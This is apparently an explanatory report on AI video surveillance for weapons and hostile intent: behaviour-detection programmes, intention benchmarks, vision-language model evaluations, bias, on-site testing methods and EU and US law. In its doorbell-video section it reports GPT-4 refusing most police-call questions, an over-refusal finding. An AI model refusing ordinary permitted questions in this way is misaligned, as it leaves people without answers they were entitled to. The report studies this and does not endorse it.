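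Adiarte and colleagues conclude that trained staff were not much better than other people in three of the four studies. The exception was Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment. Adiarte and colleagues say the police in it were significantly better at detection, but the figures they quote, 55.7% and 49.6%, are for naming the type of crime. Results for camera operators are also mixed. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators predicted violence better than novices did.

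Experience may matter more in a real control room, where an operator must first decide which camera to watch. *Looking for trouble*, a study of two trained operators at work, points out that experiments with a single scene leave out this part of the job. It found signs that the operators used their knowledge of the area, for instance by choosing different cameras by day and by night.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

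The largest attempt to infer intent from behaviour relied on people rather than software. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) spent about $900 million on it between 2007 and 2012. By 2012 it had around 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. The officers watched passengers, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and added up points for signs of stress, fear or deception. A high enough total led to questioning and a search, and a higher one led to a referral to the police.

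The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in its report *Aviation Security* (2013). At 49 airports over two years, officers selected about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, false documents, undeclared currency and outstanding warrants, but there was no category for planning an attack.

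Nearly all alerts about very rare events are false, so an arrest rate of 0.6% doesn't prove that the method failed. A comparison with randomly chosen passengers is more informative. A study for the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, found that behaviour detection was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. But GAO found that the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behaviour also started with more points, so they were more likely to reach the threshold for involving the police, which was necessary for an arrest.

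The study also had no known attackers to learn from, so its high-risk label covered people with false documents or prohibited items and people the police arrested. A method that finds nervous drug smugglers may not find a calm attacker.

Officers differed widely in how they applied the signs. The number of passengers they selected ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, and the airport explained more of this variation than any other factor. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. If a developer used the officers' selections as training labels, a model would learn these differences between airports too.

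A model might also learn to profile people by their appearance. GAO describes a small study of a similar programme in another country, where staff were more likely to refer passengers for further questioning if they had been selected for their behaviour rather than at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result to profiling.

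GAO reviewed four analyses of research on lying, which together covered more than 400 studies, and found that people recognised deception 54% of the time, barely better than chance. GAO's later review, *Aviation Security* (2017), found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behavioural signs then used to screen passengers. The signs included how a passenger swallows and how wide their eyes are open, both of which a camera on a high ceiling would probably miss.

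A lack of valid evidence doesn't prove that the signs are useless, and the department disputed the 2013 findings. But according to GAO, the TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers to ordinary passenger screening.

### How intent becomes visible

The case for reading intent from video is stronger when it rests on what people do than on how nervous they look. Someone who wants to shoot another person normally has to take out a gun, raise it and point it, and people who carry guns lawfully rarely point them at anyone. An attacker may look like a harmless person while walking down a corridor, but has to start acting differently at some point before the attack.

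Following someone can be informative for the same reason. Many people happen to walk behind a stranger, but few turn and stop whenever the stranger does for several minutes. Suppose that half of all robbers do this before a robbery, compared with one in 1,000 other pedestrians. Seeing this behaviour would then multiply the odds that someone is a robber by 500. But if one pedestrian in 100,000 is a robber, the probability that the follower is one is still only about 0.5%. Other followers might be friends trying to catch up, or parents keeping an eye on a teenager.

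A person circling a car park can stand out because the path doesn't seem to lead anywhere. In *Detecting inexplicable behaviour*, Dee and Hogg (2004) judged paths by whether they fitted a simple model of a person heading for a known goal around known obstacles. This approach doesn't depend on how common a path is, so a rare but direct route to an exit need not count as suspicious. Circling might fit no goal in the model, but the person could be looking for a car to steal or for their own. The path shows that the behaviour needs explaining, and a guard could find out the reason by asking.

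The clearest evidence of intent tends to appear last, just before an attack. If a gunman raises his weapon one second before the first shot, even perfect software has only that second to give a warning. With the 3.2-second delay from Dumitru and Spînu's trial and a human check of three to five seconds, the verified alert would come five to seven seconds after the first shot. It could still help the police find the gunman or give people elsewhere in the building time to lock a door. Following and circling can give minutes of warning, but they are much weaker evidence.

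Human operators face the same choice between speed and certainty. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, Howard, Troscianko and colleagues compared untrained viewers with 11 operators from Manchester's control room, who watched 80 one-minute clips. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, Howard says operators seem to take in more visual information to reduce ambiguity before they decide. Waiting may make a judgement more accurate, but it leaves less time to act.

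A developer can label visible actions instead of intent. Annotators can check the label "points a gun at a person" against the video, but they would have to guess at "intends to shoot". A detector trained on the first label would still flag police drills and film shoots, but it would ignore most holstered pistols.

### What intention benchmarks measure

Some recent tests of video models do include questions about intent. The largest discussed here, from *IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life, such as why a man points at a screen while talking to a child (to draw the child's attention). Other questions are about how someone carries out an intention, or what happened before or after an action. Each question has five possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues kept an example only if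 three annotators agreed that it met their criteria, including that the main action was visible.

People answered 78.5% of the test questions correctly, and Li and colleagues' best system answered 64.8%. GPT-4 reached 54.6% without seeing the videos, slightly more than the 51.4% of a basic video model. Common sense about why people usually do things is therefore enough to answer many of the questions. It would help less with detecting threats, because people usually have a harmless reason for putting a shirt in a bag or walking round a car park.

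To make the test harder, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong answer with a close variant of the right one, such as "to drive stroller" next to "to push stroller". When the variant used a similar verb, accuracy fell to 59.7% for their best system and 76.2% for people. This tests whether a model can tell similarly worded options apart, but both answers describe much the same intent.

A newer model has scored higher than people on the original questions. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on IntentQA, and it reached 85.2% on the test set. They didn't report its accuracy without the videos, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from making better use of them.

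Having the right answer among the options also makes the task easier, so Rahimi and colleagues tested a version in which one model proposes possible intentions and another chooses between them. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct ones. The two-step method scored 19.2, compared with 13.2 for a model trained to answer directly and 19.8 for the same model without that training. Correct answers can score low on this measure, since "to cool down" and "because he is hot" share no words, and the scores can't be compared with the 85.2% accuracy. But they provide little evidence that the two-step method helps when nobody supplies the options.

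Rahimi and colleagues designed their system for helpful robots and assume the person in the video is "neither deceptive nor pursuing unattainable goals", so they can treat the person's visible goal as the intention. Someone making coffee has no reason to hide it, and a robot that guesses wrong can ask. A shoplifter may deliberately behave like a customer, so the most natural explanation of the footage could be the one the shoplifter wants people to believe.

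One small test included an example of concealment. Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, asked four models about 30 images, mostly from stock photo sites. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 30 for intentions, but none of the four recognised that a person meant to cheat in an exam, and they described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". The models are now old, and newer ones may well recognise the cheating. But Wen and colleagues had excluded images with ambiguous cues, so the intention in this image was meant to be clear.

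Troscianko and colleagues' matched scenes are closer to what a security camera records. A benchmark for hostile intent could likewise pair similar clips, only one of which leads to harm. It could also stop the clips 30, 10 and 2 seconds before the act to test whether a model detects the danger in time for someone to respond.

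## Do vision-language models judge threats better?

With a vision-language model, a shop owner can replace labelled videos of thefts with a written instruction, such as "Raise an alert if someone hides goods and walks past the till." How well this works depends on whether the instruction can convey what counts as theft as well as labelled videos do, and whether the model applies it consistently.

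### A rule in place of labels

Someone still has to decide what counts as a threat when a vision-language model judges the video. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, could recognise abnormal behaviour in one- to three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech test videos. When the prompt defined abnormal behaviour as anything out of the ordinary, unexpected or unsafe, the model flagged 4.5% of the abnormal three-second clips. When the prompt also included the dataset's own list of abnormal events, the model flagged 53.3%, but precision fell from 100% to 81%. On CHAD, a dataset with sharper images, the model never flagged more than 34% of the abnormal clips, even with the list.

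Yao and colleagues attribute the low recall to a bias towards answering "normal". Some of the misses may have a simpler cause. The model could have recognised a bicycle and sensibly judged it normal, although the dataset counts cycling as abnormal. If so, the list helped by supplying the campus's definition of abnormal. This is an advantage over a trained detector, which would need new labels whenever the definition changed.

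The prompt's wording affects the results even when the definition stays the same. ChatGPT wrote the prompt above as one of three versions that were meant to differ only in how detailed they were. With the longest version and the same list of events, the model flagged 8.9% of the abnormal clips instead of 53.3%.

A written rule can also be as debatable as a label. For *SmartHome-Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the camera maker Wyze, collected 1,203 home camera videos from public sources such as YouTube. Their rules count a pet alone outdoors as abnormal, and many cat owners would disagree. When annotators could not agree because a video gave too little context, they labelled it "vague abnormal". The scoring treated these videos as abnormal, so a model that classified one as normal was marked wrong.

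Five commercial models from 2024 classified 57% to 71% of these videos correctly when asked a plain question. With a definition of abnormal events and a request to reason step by step, they reached 69% to 74%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the longer prompt worked mainly like a higher threshold. Its recall fell from 81% to 60% and its precision rose from 70% to 83%, so its accuracy hardly changed.

The customer also relies on the model's original training data, which nobody has checked for suitability to the site. The data may include little footage from ceiling cameras, or many videos of crime in shops and few of ordinary shopping. It may even include the test videos from UCF-Crime, which has been public since 2018, in which case a high score could partly reflect memorization.

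### 928 doorbell videos

An early study shows how much a model's judgment can depend on the question it is asked. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet on 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. Owners in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York had shared the videos publicly in 2019. Amazon had said it was exploring such models for new Ring products.

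Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. The models received up to ten frames and the information that an unfamiliar person was near someone's home. In separate prompts, the researchers asked whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. They ran each prompt three times per video, which gave 2,784 answers per model and question:

| Model | Question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refusal |
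|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Crime? | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4 | Police? | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini | Crime? | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini | Police? | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude | Crime? | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude | Police? | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Human annotators found a theft or break-in, including attempts, in 39% of the videos. Two people labelled each video, and 40% of the videos needed a third annotator because the first two disagreed on at least one question. The questions included the person's skin tone on a six-point scale, so the 40% doesn't measure how often they disagreed about whether a crime occurred.

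Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police 1,284 times. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency. The two answers can be compatible, because a person who sees a 20% chance of a burglary might reasonably call the police. But a model that weighed the risk in this way should recommend the police much more often when there is a crime. The last column assumes that one visitor in 100 is committing a crime:

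| Model | "Call the police", videos with a crime | "Call the police", videos without a crime | Probability of a crime after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without refusals | 39% | 12% | 3.2% |
| Gemini | 58% | 38% | 1.5% |
| Claude | 47% | 43% | 1.1% |

Claude's recommendation provided almost no evidence of a crime. GPT-4's was more informative, but GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 81% of the time.

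With the activity and other measured factors held constant, filming at night raised the share of "yes" answers to the police question by 33 to 48 percentage points across the three models, more than a theft did for any model. Each model's three answers to the same question mostly agreed, so asking again would rarely have exposed a mistake. Different models often disagreed, and Gemini and Claude gave different types of answer for 65% of the videos.

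These three models are now obsolete, so the counts don't show how a current model would answer. A buyer can still use the method by asking a new model both questions about the same footage and comparing its answers for harmless and criminal visits.

### Small models that run on local computers

Some operators can't send footage to an outside company and need a model small enough for their own computers. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, tested four such models on RWF-2000, the collection of fights and ordinary scenes, without training them for the task. Each model described a clip in words, and a separate text model chose the label that best fitted the description. The researchers then repeated the test with privacy filters that blurred faces or replaced whole bodies with generated ones:

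| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Change in accuracy, faces blurred | Change in accuracy, bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | 86.3% | 20.5% | −5.0 points | −4.0 points |
| VideoLLaMA-3 (7B) | 83.3% | 8.5% | −2.5 points | −8.8 points |
| NVILA (8B) | 82.5% | 14.0% | −1.8 points | −11.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 82.3% | 24.5% | −4.8 points | −6.5 points |

These accuracies are close to the 82.8% that Coşkun and colleagues' detector reached after training on RWF-2000, and well above the 66.7% it reached without that training. The comparison is rough, because the two teams may have used different test clips and the vision-language models' original training data may have included RWF-2000. Still, it suggests that broad training can reduce the loss of accuracy on footage from unfamiliar cameras.

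The false positives would be a serious problem in practice. If a camera sent VideoLLaMA-3 one clip every five seconds, and its footage was as difficult as the harmless clips in the test, the model would raise about 61 false alarms an hour. Blurring faces raised the false positive rate of all four models by 2 to 10.5 percentage points, although it hardly changes what a fight looks like. Benschop and colleagues attribute the larger loss from replacing bodies to inconsistencies that the filter introduced into the video.

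Giving a model a few worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, has unpredictable effects. On UCF-Crime, Benschop and colleagues found that examples raised accuracy on average for the kinds of crime they covered, but tended to increase false positives. Using different prompts on the same dataset, Borodin and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Examples made five of their six models less accurate, mainly because the models flagged fewer crimes. Qwen2.5-VL (7B) recognised 87% of the abnormal videos with a two-sentence instruction, but 30% when examples were added.

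Training on labelled videos made Gemma-3 more accurate and less sensitive to the type of prompt. In Borodin and colleagues' test, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 81% across four types of prompt before training, and from 89% to 91% after training on the 1,610 labelled UCF-Crime videos. The most dependable results therefore still relied on labels, including those for thefts that look like shopping.

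Measuring false alarms only on entirely harmless videos can give too favourable a picture. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) asked four older models about single frames from UCF-Crime, with questions such as whether the frame showed a fight. People checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos for visible signs of the crime in question. The researchers also asked about all 13 kinds of crime in 50 normal videos. These are the shares of frames that each model flagged, averaged over three wordings of the question:

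| Model | Crime visible | Crime video, crime not visible | Normal video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6.4% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55.0% | 17.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82.0% | 41.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL flagged harmless frames about 90 times as often when they came from a crime video as when they came from a video without crime. Moments just before or after a fight can look like a fight, and the setting may also have influenced the answers. Even at the lower rate, 0.07%, the model would flag about 4,000 harmless frames a day for each kind of crime at the imaginary school with 200 cameras.

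Wording affected these models too. When Cavasin and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.5 to judge whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, it output "uncertain" for 80% of the frames. Their software treated "uncertain" as no alert, so an operator would not have seen those frames.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro on police video

Larger and newer models do better, but they still report events that did not happen. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested three models released in 2026 on 118 minutes of British police body-camera footage from 27 recordings. The models had to list events such as handcuffing or Taser use, with start and end times, and write down who said what. GPT-5 then converted each list into a common format.

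Another AI model checked whether the recording supported each event. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events. It found no adequate support for 14.2% of the events reported by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.7% of those from Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 29.5% of those from Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the smallest of the three. The researchers' own system, which combined specialised components with GPT-5, did slightly better than Gemini, at 13.6%. Gemini also failed to identify the right type of speaker (officer, member of the public or other) for 31% of the utterances.

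The test footage differs from ordinary surveillance video in ways that could raise or lower the models' scores. A body camera films people from close up and records sound, but it shakes and its view is often partly blocked. News outlets had published most of the recordings, so the footage or reports of the incidents may have been in the models' training data. Gemini's score for finding events, which combines precision and recall, was 60.6 out of 100 overall and 44.9 on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise.

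A false event in a fluent report could mislead a guard more than a mistaken box around a bag of crisps, because the guard can see what is in the box. Mustafa and Husain recommend that a person check every output against the footage before using it. Checking would take up some of the time the software saves, but they did not measure how much.

### Do the models treat groups differently?

In the doorbell study, the effect of the neighbourhood was clearer than that of the person's skin tone. The prompts did not mention the location, but the videos showed houses and streets. With the activity, time of day and other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often where more of the residents were white. GPT-4's rate was about 13 percentage points lower in neighbourhoods that were 80% white than in those that were 40% white, and Gemini's was about 6 points lower.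 For Claude, the difference could have been due to chance.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to recommend calling the police in minority neighbourhoods, but a simpler comparison shows the opposite for Gemini when the videos showed a crime. It recommended calling the police for 65% of those from majority-white neighbourhoods and 52% of those from other neighbourhoods. No model showed a clear difference between neighbourhoods for harmless videos. GPT-4's result is based on only 257 videos because it refused to answer about the rest. None of the models recommended calling the police significantly more often for people with darker skin, and Gemini did so slightly less often.

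Other tests have found bias against individuals. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko in which models captioned AI-generated images of crime-related scenes. The models were more likely to mention violence and to describe weapons that weren't there when the image showed a Black man. Such an error could cause a phone to be reported as a gun before any guard looks at the picture.

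*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on 1,505 photographs of faces, with questions such as whether the person looked threatening or should be stopped at a checkpoint. The only defensible answer to nearly all of these questions was "Cannot tell". GPT-5.2 answered 86% of the legal and security questions correctly, Qwen3-VL 46% and Llama 3.2 7%. The older Qwen2.5-VL scored 83%, so a newer version of a model can do worse than the one it replaces.

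The rate of unfavourable answers to these questions differed little between groups, on average by 1.2 percentage points by age, 1.8 by gender and 2.1 by race. But a model that called everyone suspicious would also show little difference between groups. And when unfavourable answers are rare, a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio. On health questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces, a ninefold difference.

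Results from text are mixed as well. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave 11 language models transcripts of emergency calls, with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, the description made no measurable difference. It made the response slightly more urgent for a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar but less urgent for a man following someone home, effects that an average over all scenarios would have hidden.

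### Labels, shift and intent

Vision-language models help most with labels. An operator can try a new definition in minutes, without collecting a training set, and revise the definition if the alerts are irrelevant. The operator still needs labelled footage to choose between prompts, because small changes in wording can determine whether a model finds most of the events or hardly any.

Vision-language models probably help with distribution shift too, as the results on RWF-2000 suggest, but it is uncertain how much, because the developers' training data is hard to check. The models are also still sensitive to changes in the picture or sound, such as blurred faces and crowd noise. Most of the accuracy figures above come from small or superseded models, and the strongest current ones would probably score higher. However, a higher score on short, selected clips would not show that a model can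 monitor hundreds of cameras all day with only a few false alarms.

Intent remains the hardest of the three to judge, because a model can't distinguish between two people who look the same on video from the footage alone. Unlike an ordinary weapon detector, a vision-language model can also take information from the operator in words, such as a list of plain-clothes officers on duty or a note that a courier will collect boxes at ten. Somebody would have to keep this information up to date, and none of these studies tested whether a model uses it correctly.

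## How can anyone tell whether a system works at a given site?

Published scores can help a buyer compare products, but they come from footage from other sites. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. A school or station can partly answer that question for its own cameras by testing the software before relying on it.

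### Problems with a vendor's accuracy figure

A claim of 99% accuracy means little unless the buyer knows how common guns were in the test. If one clip in 1,000 showed a gun, software that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate. If half the clips showed guns, 99% accuracy would be impressive. Even then, the result would apply only to footage like the vendor's, and the buyer rarely knows what that footage looked like.

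The test may also have been too easy because it used frames from the same videos as the training set. If the vendor takes two frames a second and puts a random fifth of them in the test set, about 96% of the test frames have a neighbour half a second away in the training set. A buyer should ask how many cameras and sites the test covered, because 10,000 frames from five cameras show only five views.

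### A test in six steps

1. Write down which events should raise an alert and how quickly. The rules should cover awkward cases, such as toy guns and police officers' holstered pistols.
2. Split the footage by camera and place. If the vendor adjusts the model with local footage, keep some cameras out of training to see how the model handles an unfamiliar view. For the other cameras, test on later days.
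3. Have at least three people label a sample of local footage independently, without seeing the software's output, since suggestions influence annotators. Keep their individual votes, because guards will probably disagree about the same clips.
4. Run drills in which people carry replica weapons past the cameras. Choose the place, distance, lighting, clothing and weapon at random, so that the test doesn't consist of easy cases. Warn the police and everyone in the building beforehand.
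5. Run the software on ordinary days, at the threshold the site will actually use, and check every alert.
6. Report three results separately: false alarms per camera-day (one camera running for one day), irrelevant alerts per camera-day, and missed events. Give each result before and after human review.

Test results need to list false alarms, irrelevant alerts and missed guns separately because the remedies differ. If umbrellas cause false alarms, the vendor can raise the alert threshold or train the model on more images of umbrellas. To avoid irrelevant alerts, such as those about a police officer's pistol, the site would have to change the settings or tell reviewers who is on duty. If the system misses a gun, the site may need a lower threshold or another camera.

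### How many drills are enough?

Suppose the software detects the weapon in all 60 drills. If its true miss rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the test can't rule out a miss rate of about 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

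| Independent drills | Upper limit on the miss rate, no misses | Upper limit, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Drills in the same place are rarely independent. Suppose the 60 drills are split evenly among six places, and the outcome depends entirely on the camera's view. The site then has only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 39%. Spreading the drills over more cameras is therefore more useful than repeating them in one corridor.

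### How many ordinary days?

The rule of three also works for false alarms. If a system raises none in 30 camera-days, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten camera-days. That would mean 20 false alarms a day at the imaginary school with 200 cameras, so a clean month on a single camera is weak evidence that false alarms will be rare across the school.

Running all 200 cameras for 30 days gives 6,000 camera-days. If there were no false alarms in that time, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be one every ten days for the whole school. If there were 18, the estimate would be 0.6 a day, with a 95% range of about 0.36 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is larger, because one camera facing an umbrella stand could cause most of the 18. A test in June would also miss dark afternoons and winter coats, so it is better to spread the 30 days over the year.

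Footage from ordinary days can't show how many guns the software misses, because it usually contains none. For more common events, such as people climbing a fence, labellers can check a random sample of the footage that raised no alert. Suppose the software flags 100 of 100,000 clips, 80 of them correctly, and labellers find two missed intrusions in 1,000 unflagged clips. That suggests about 200 misses in total and a recall of 80/280, or 29%. But with only two misses in the sample, the total could plausibly be from 24 to 720, which puts recall between 10% and 77%.

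Comparing alerts with incidents that staff reported independently takes less work, but it probably overestimates recall because staff are more likely to notice obvious incidents.

### What drills with actors leave out

Drills probably make the software look better than it is. The detectors in the CCTV-Gun experiments did better on unfamiliar staged footage than on unfamiliar footage of real crimes, although poor image quality caused some of that gap.

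A school may run its drills in an empty building for safety, so the results won't show how the system performs when a crowd hides the gun. Some threats are too dangerous to stage. Liu and colleagues note that datasets recorded with actors lack severe events such as explosions. Drills also can't test whether software recognises hostile intent, because the actors have none. And if the vendor's reviewers know about a drill in advance, they may perform better than usual.

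### How early does the alert come?

In each drill, testers should record the time from the weapon's first appearance on camera until the alert reaches someone who can act, including the time taken by any human check. The site can then set a deadline and count later alerts as misses. If the software detects 57 of 60 weapons but only 42 of the alerts arrive within ten seconds, its recall falls from 95% to 70%.

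For recorded datasets, Liu and colleagues propose a measure called latency-aware average precision (LaAP), which gives more credit for early detections. If Δ is the share of the event that has passed at the moment of detection, the credit is:

*s*(Δ) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−7(2Δ − 1)))

| Share of the event that has passed | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.03 |
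| 100% | 0.00 |

An event can have several detections, which must be more than 16 frames apart. The event's score is their weighted average, with each detection weighted half as much as the one before. An event with no detections scores zero. The average score over all events replaces recall in the calculation of average precision (AP).

Liu and colleagues rearranged VadCLIP's scores within each event. Its AUC stayed at 0.900, but its LaAP was 0.783 when the high scores came first and 0.675 when they came last.

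Published detectors also differ more in LaAP than in the usual scores. On UCF-Crime, RTFM and MGFN had almost the same AUC (0.859 and 0.863) and AP (0.388 and 0.384), but their LaAPs were 0.480 and 0.761. Rearranging VadCLIP's scores produced a gap less than half as large, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference. LaAP weights every event equally, whereas AUC and AP give more weight to long events. MGFN may therefore have caught more of the short events, whether or not it also warned sooner.

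LaAP also depends on when annotators think an event ends, which is what they disagree about most. An alert 12 seconds into the 17-second shooting at Antioch High School would get a credit of 0.05. If the annotators included the aftermath and marked a full minute as abnormal, the same alert would get 0.99. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the median of several annotators' times. A delay in seconds is easier to interpret for a site's own drills.

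### Noticing changes after installation

A system that passed its test can stop working well when a cleaner knocks a camera, a new cupboard blocks the view or the vendor updates the model. Operators can look for such changes without labelling any footage:

- Software can compare the fixed parts of each camera's view, such as walls and doorways, with a stored picture. This should reveal a camera that someone has moved or covered.
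- If the system also detects people, the operator can track how many it finds on each camera. A drop from 400 a day to 30 on a normal school day suggests that something is wrong.
- The operator can track the number of alerts. If a school normally gets 18 a month, chance alone would produce 30 or more in only about 0.6% of months, assuming the alerts are independent.
- A second model can try to tell recent footage from the footage used in the original test. If it succeeds, the footage has changed.

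A fall in the number of alerts is harder to interpret than a rise, because a fault can also reduce false alarms. For example, a camera that points at the ceiling raises none, but it will miss every gun. Counting alerts on individual cameras doesn't help much, because at 18 alerts a month across 200 cameras, more than half of the cameras would normally raise none in six months.

A change in the footage doesn't necessarily make the detector worse. For example, a second model could easily tell summer footage from winter footage even if the detector worked equally well on both. In Shen and colleagues' hospital data, a measure of such differences was only a rough guide to performance. These checks are therefore better for deciding where to run new drills than for estimating how many guns the software misses.

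Updates are easier to test, because the site can run the old and new versions on its saved drill recordings. Suppose the new version misses eight weapons that the old one detected, and detects one that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The site should withhold some recordings from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the new version to them.

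### What European law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act deals with label quality and distribution shift, but applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The data must also take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires.

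Article 10 also covers how developers label and clean their data, and what they assume the data measure. Developers of a threat detector might assume, for example, that the label "gun" indicates danger. But the article sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, and it doesn't require a trial at each customer's site.

Most weapon detectors will probably not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists examples of police systems that would generally fall outside that class, including software that detects weapons or suspicious parcels, and software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone. The Act's other categories, such as critical infrastructure, could still cover some installations. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's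 purpose, so it doesn't affect whether a use is on the Act's high-risk list.

Adding functions to a system can change its classification. The high-risk list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes remote biometric identification and emotion recognition. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the draft counts gait as biometric data, so software that recognises suspects by their walk could be high-risk. According to the European Commission, the Act may prohibit tools that predict criminal behaviour at borders, for example by reading "criminal intent" from someone's gaze.

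As of late 2026, Article 10 isn't yet binding, even on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the categories discussed here. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

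Some older systems may never have to comply with the EU AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule applies to systems for public authorities. Buyers can write Article 10's requirements into their contracts whether or not the Act applies to the product.

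### What American rules require

Recent proposals in American states focus on installing detection systems. Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, reported in March that Georgia's House had passed a bill requiring weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools, though conventional metal detectors would also meet the requirement. Lawmakers in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills, and a Tennessee legislator had proposed grants for pilot projects. Blad mentions no requirement in these bills to measure how often a system misses weapons or raises false alarms. She adds that no federal agency tracks the use of AI weapons detection.

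The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against vendors that exaggerate. It alleged that Evolv, which makes walk-through AI scanners, had deceptively advertised their ability to detect weapons. A 2024 settlement barred the company from making "unsupported claims", according to Undark. Evolv admitted no wrongdoing and offered 65 school districts an early end to their contracts, which five accepted, as Blad reports. The settlement may make vendors advertise more carefully, but even a well-supported claim may be based on footage from other sites.
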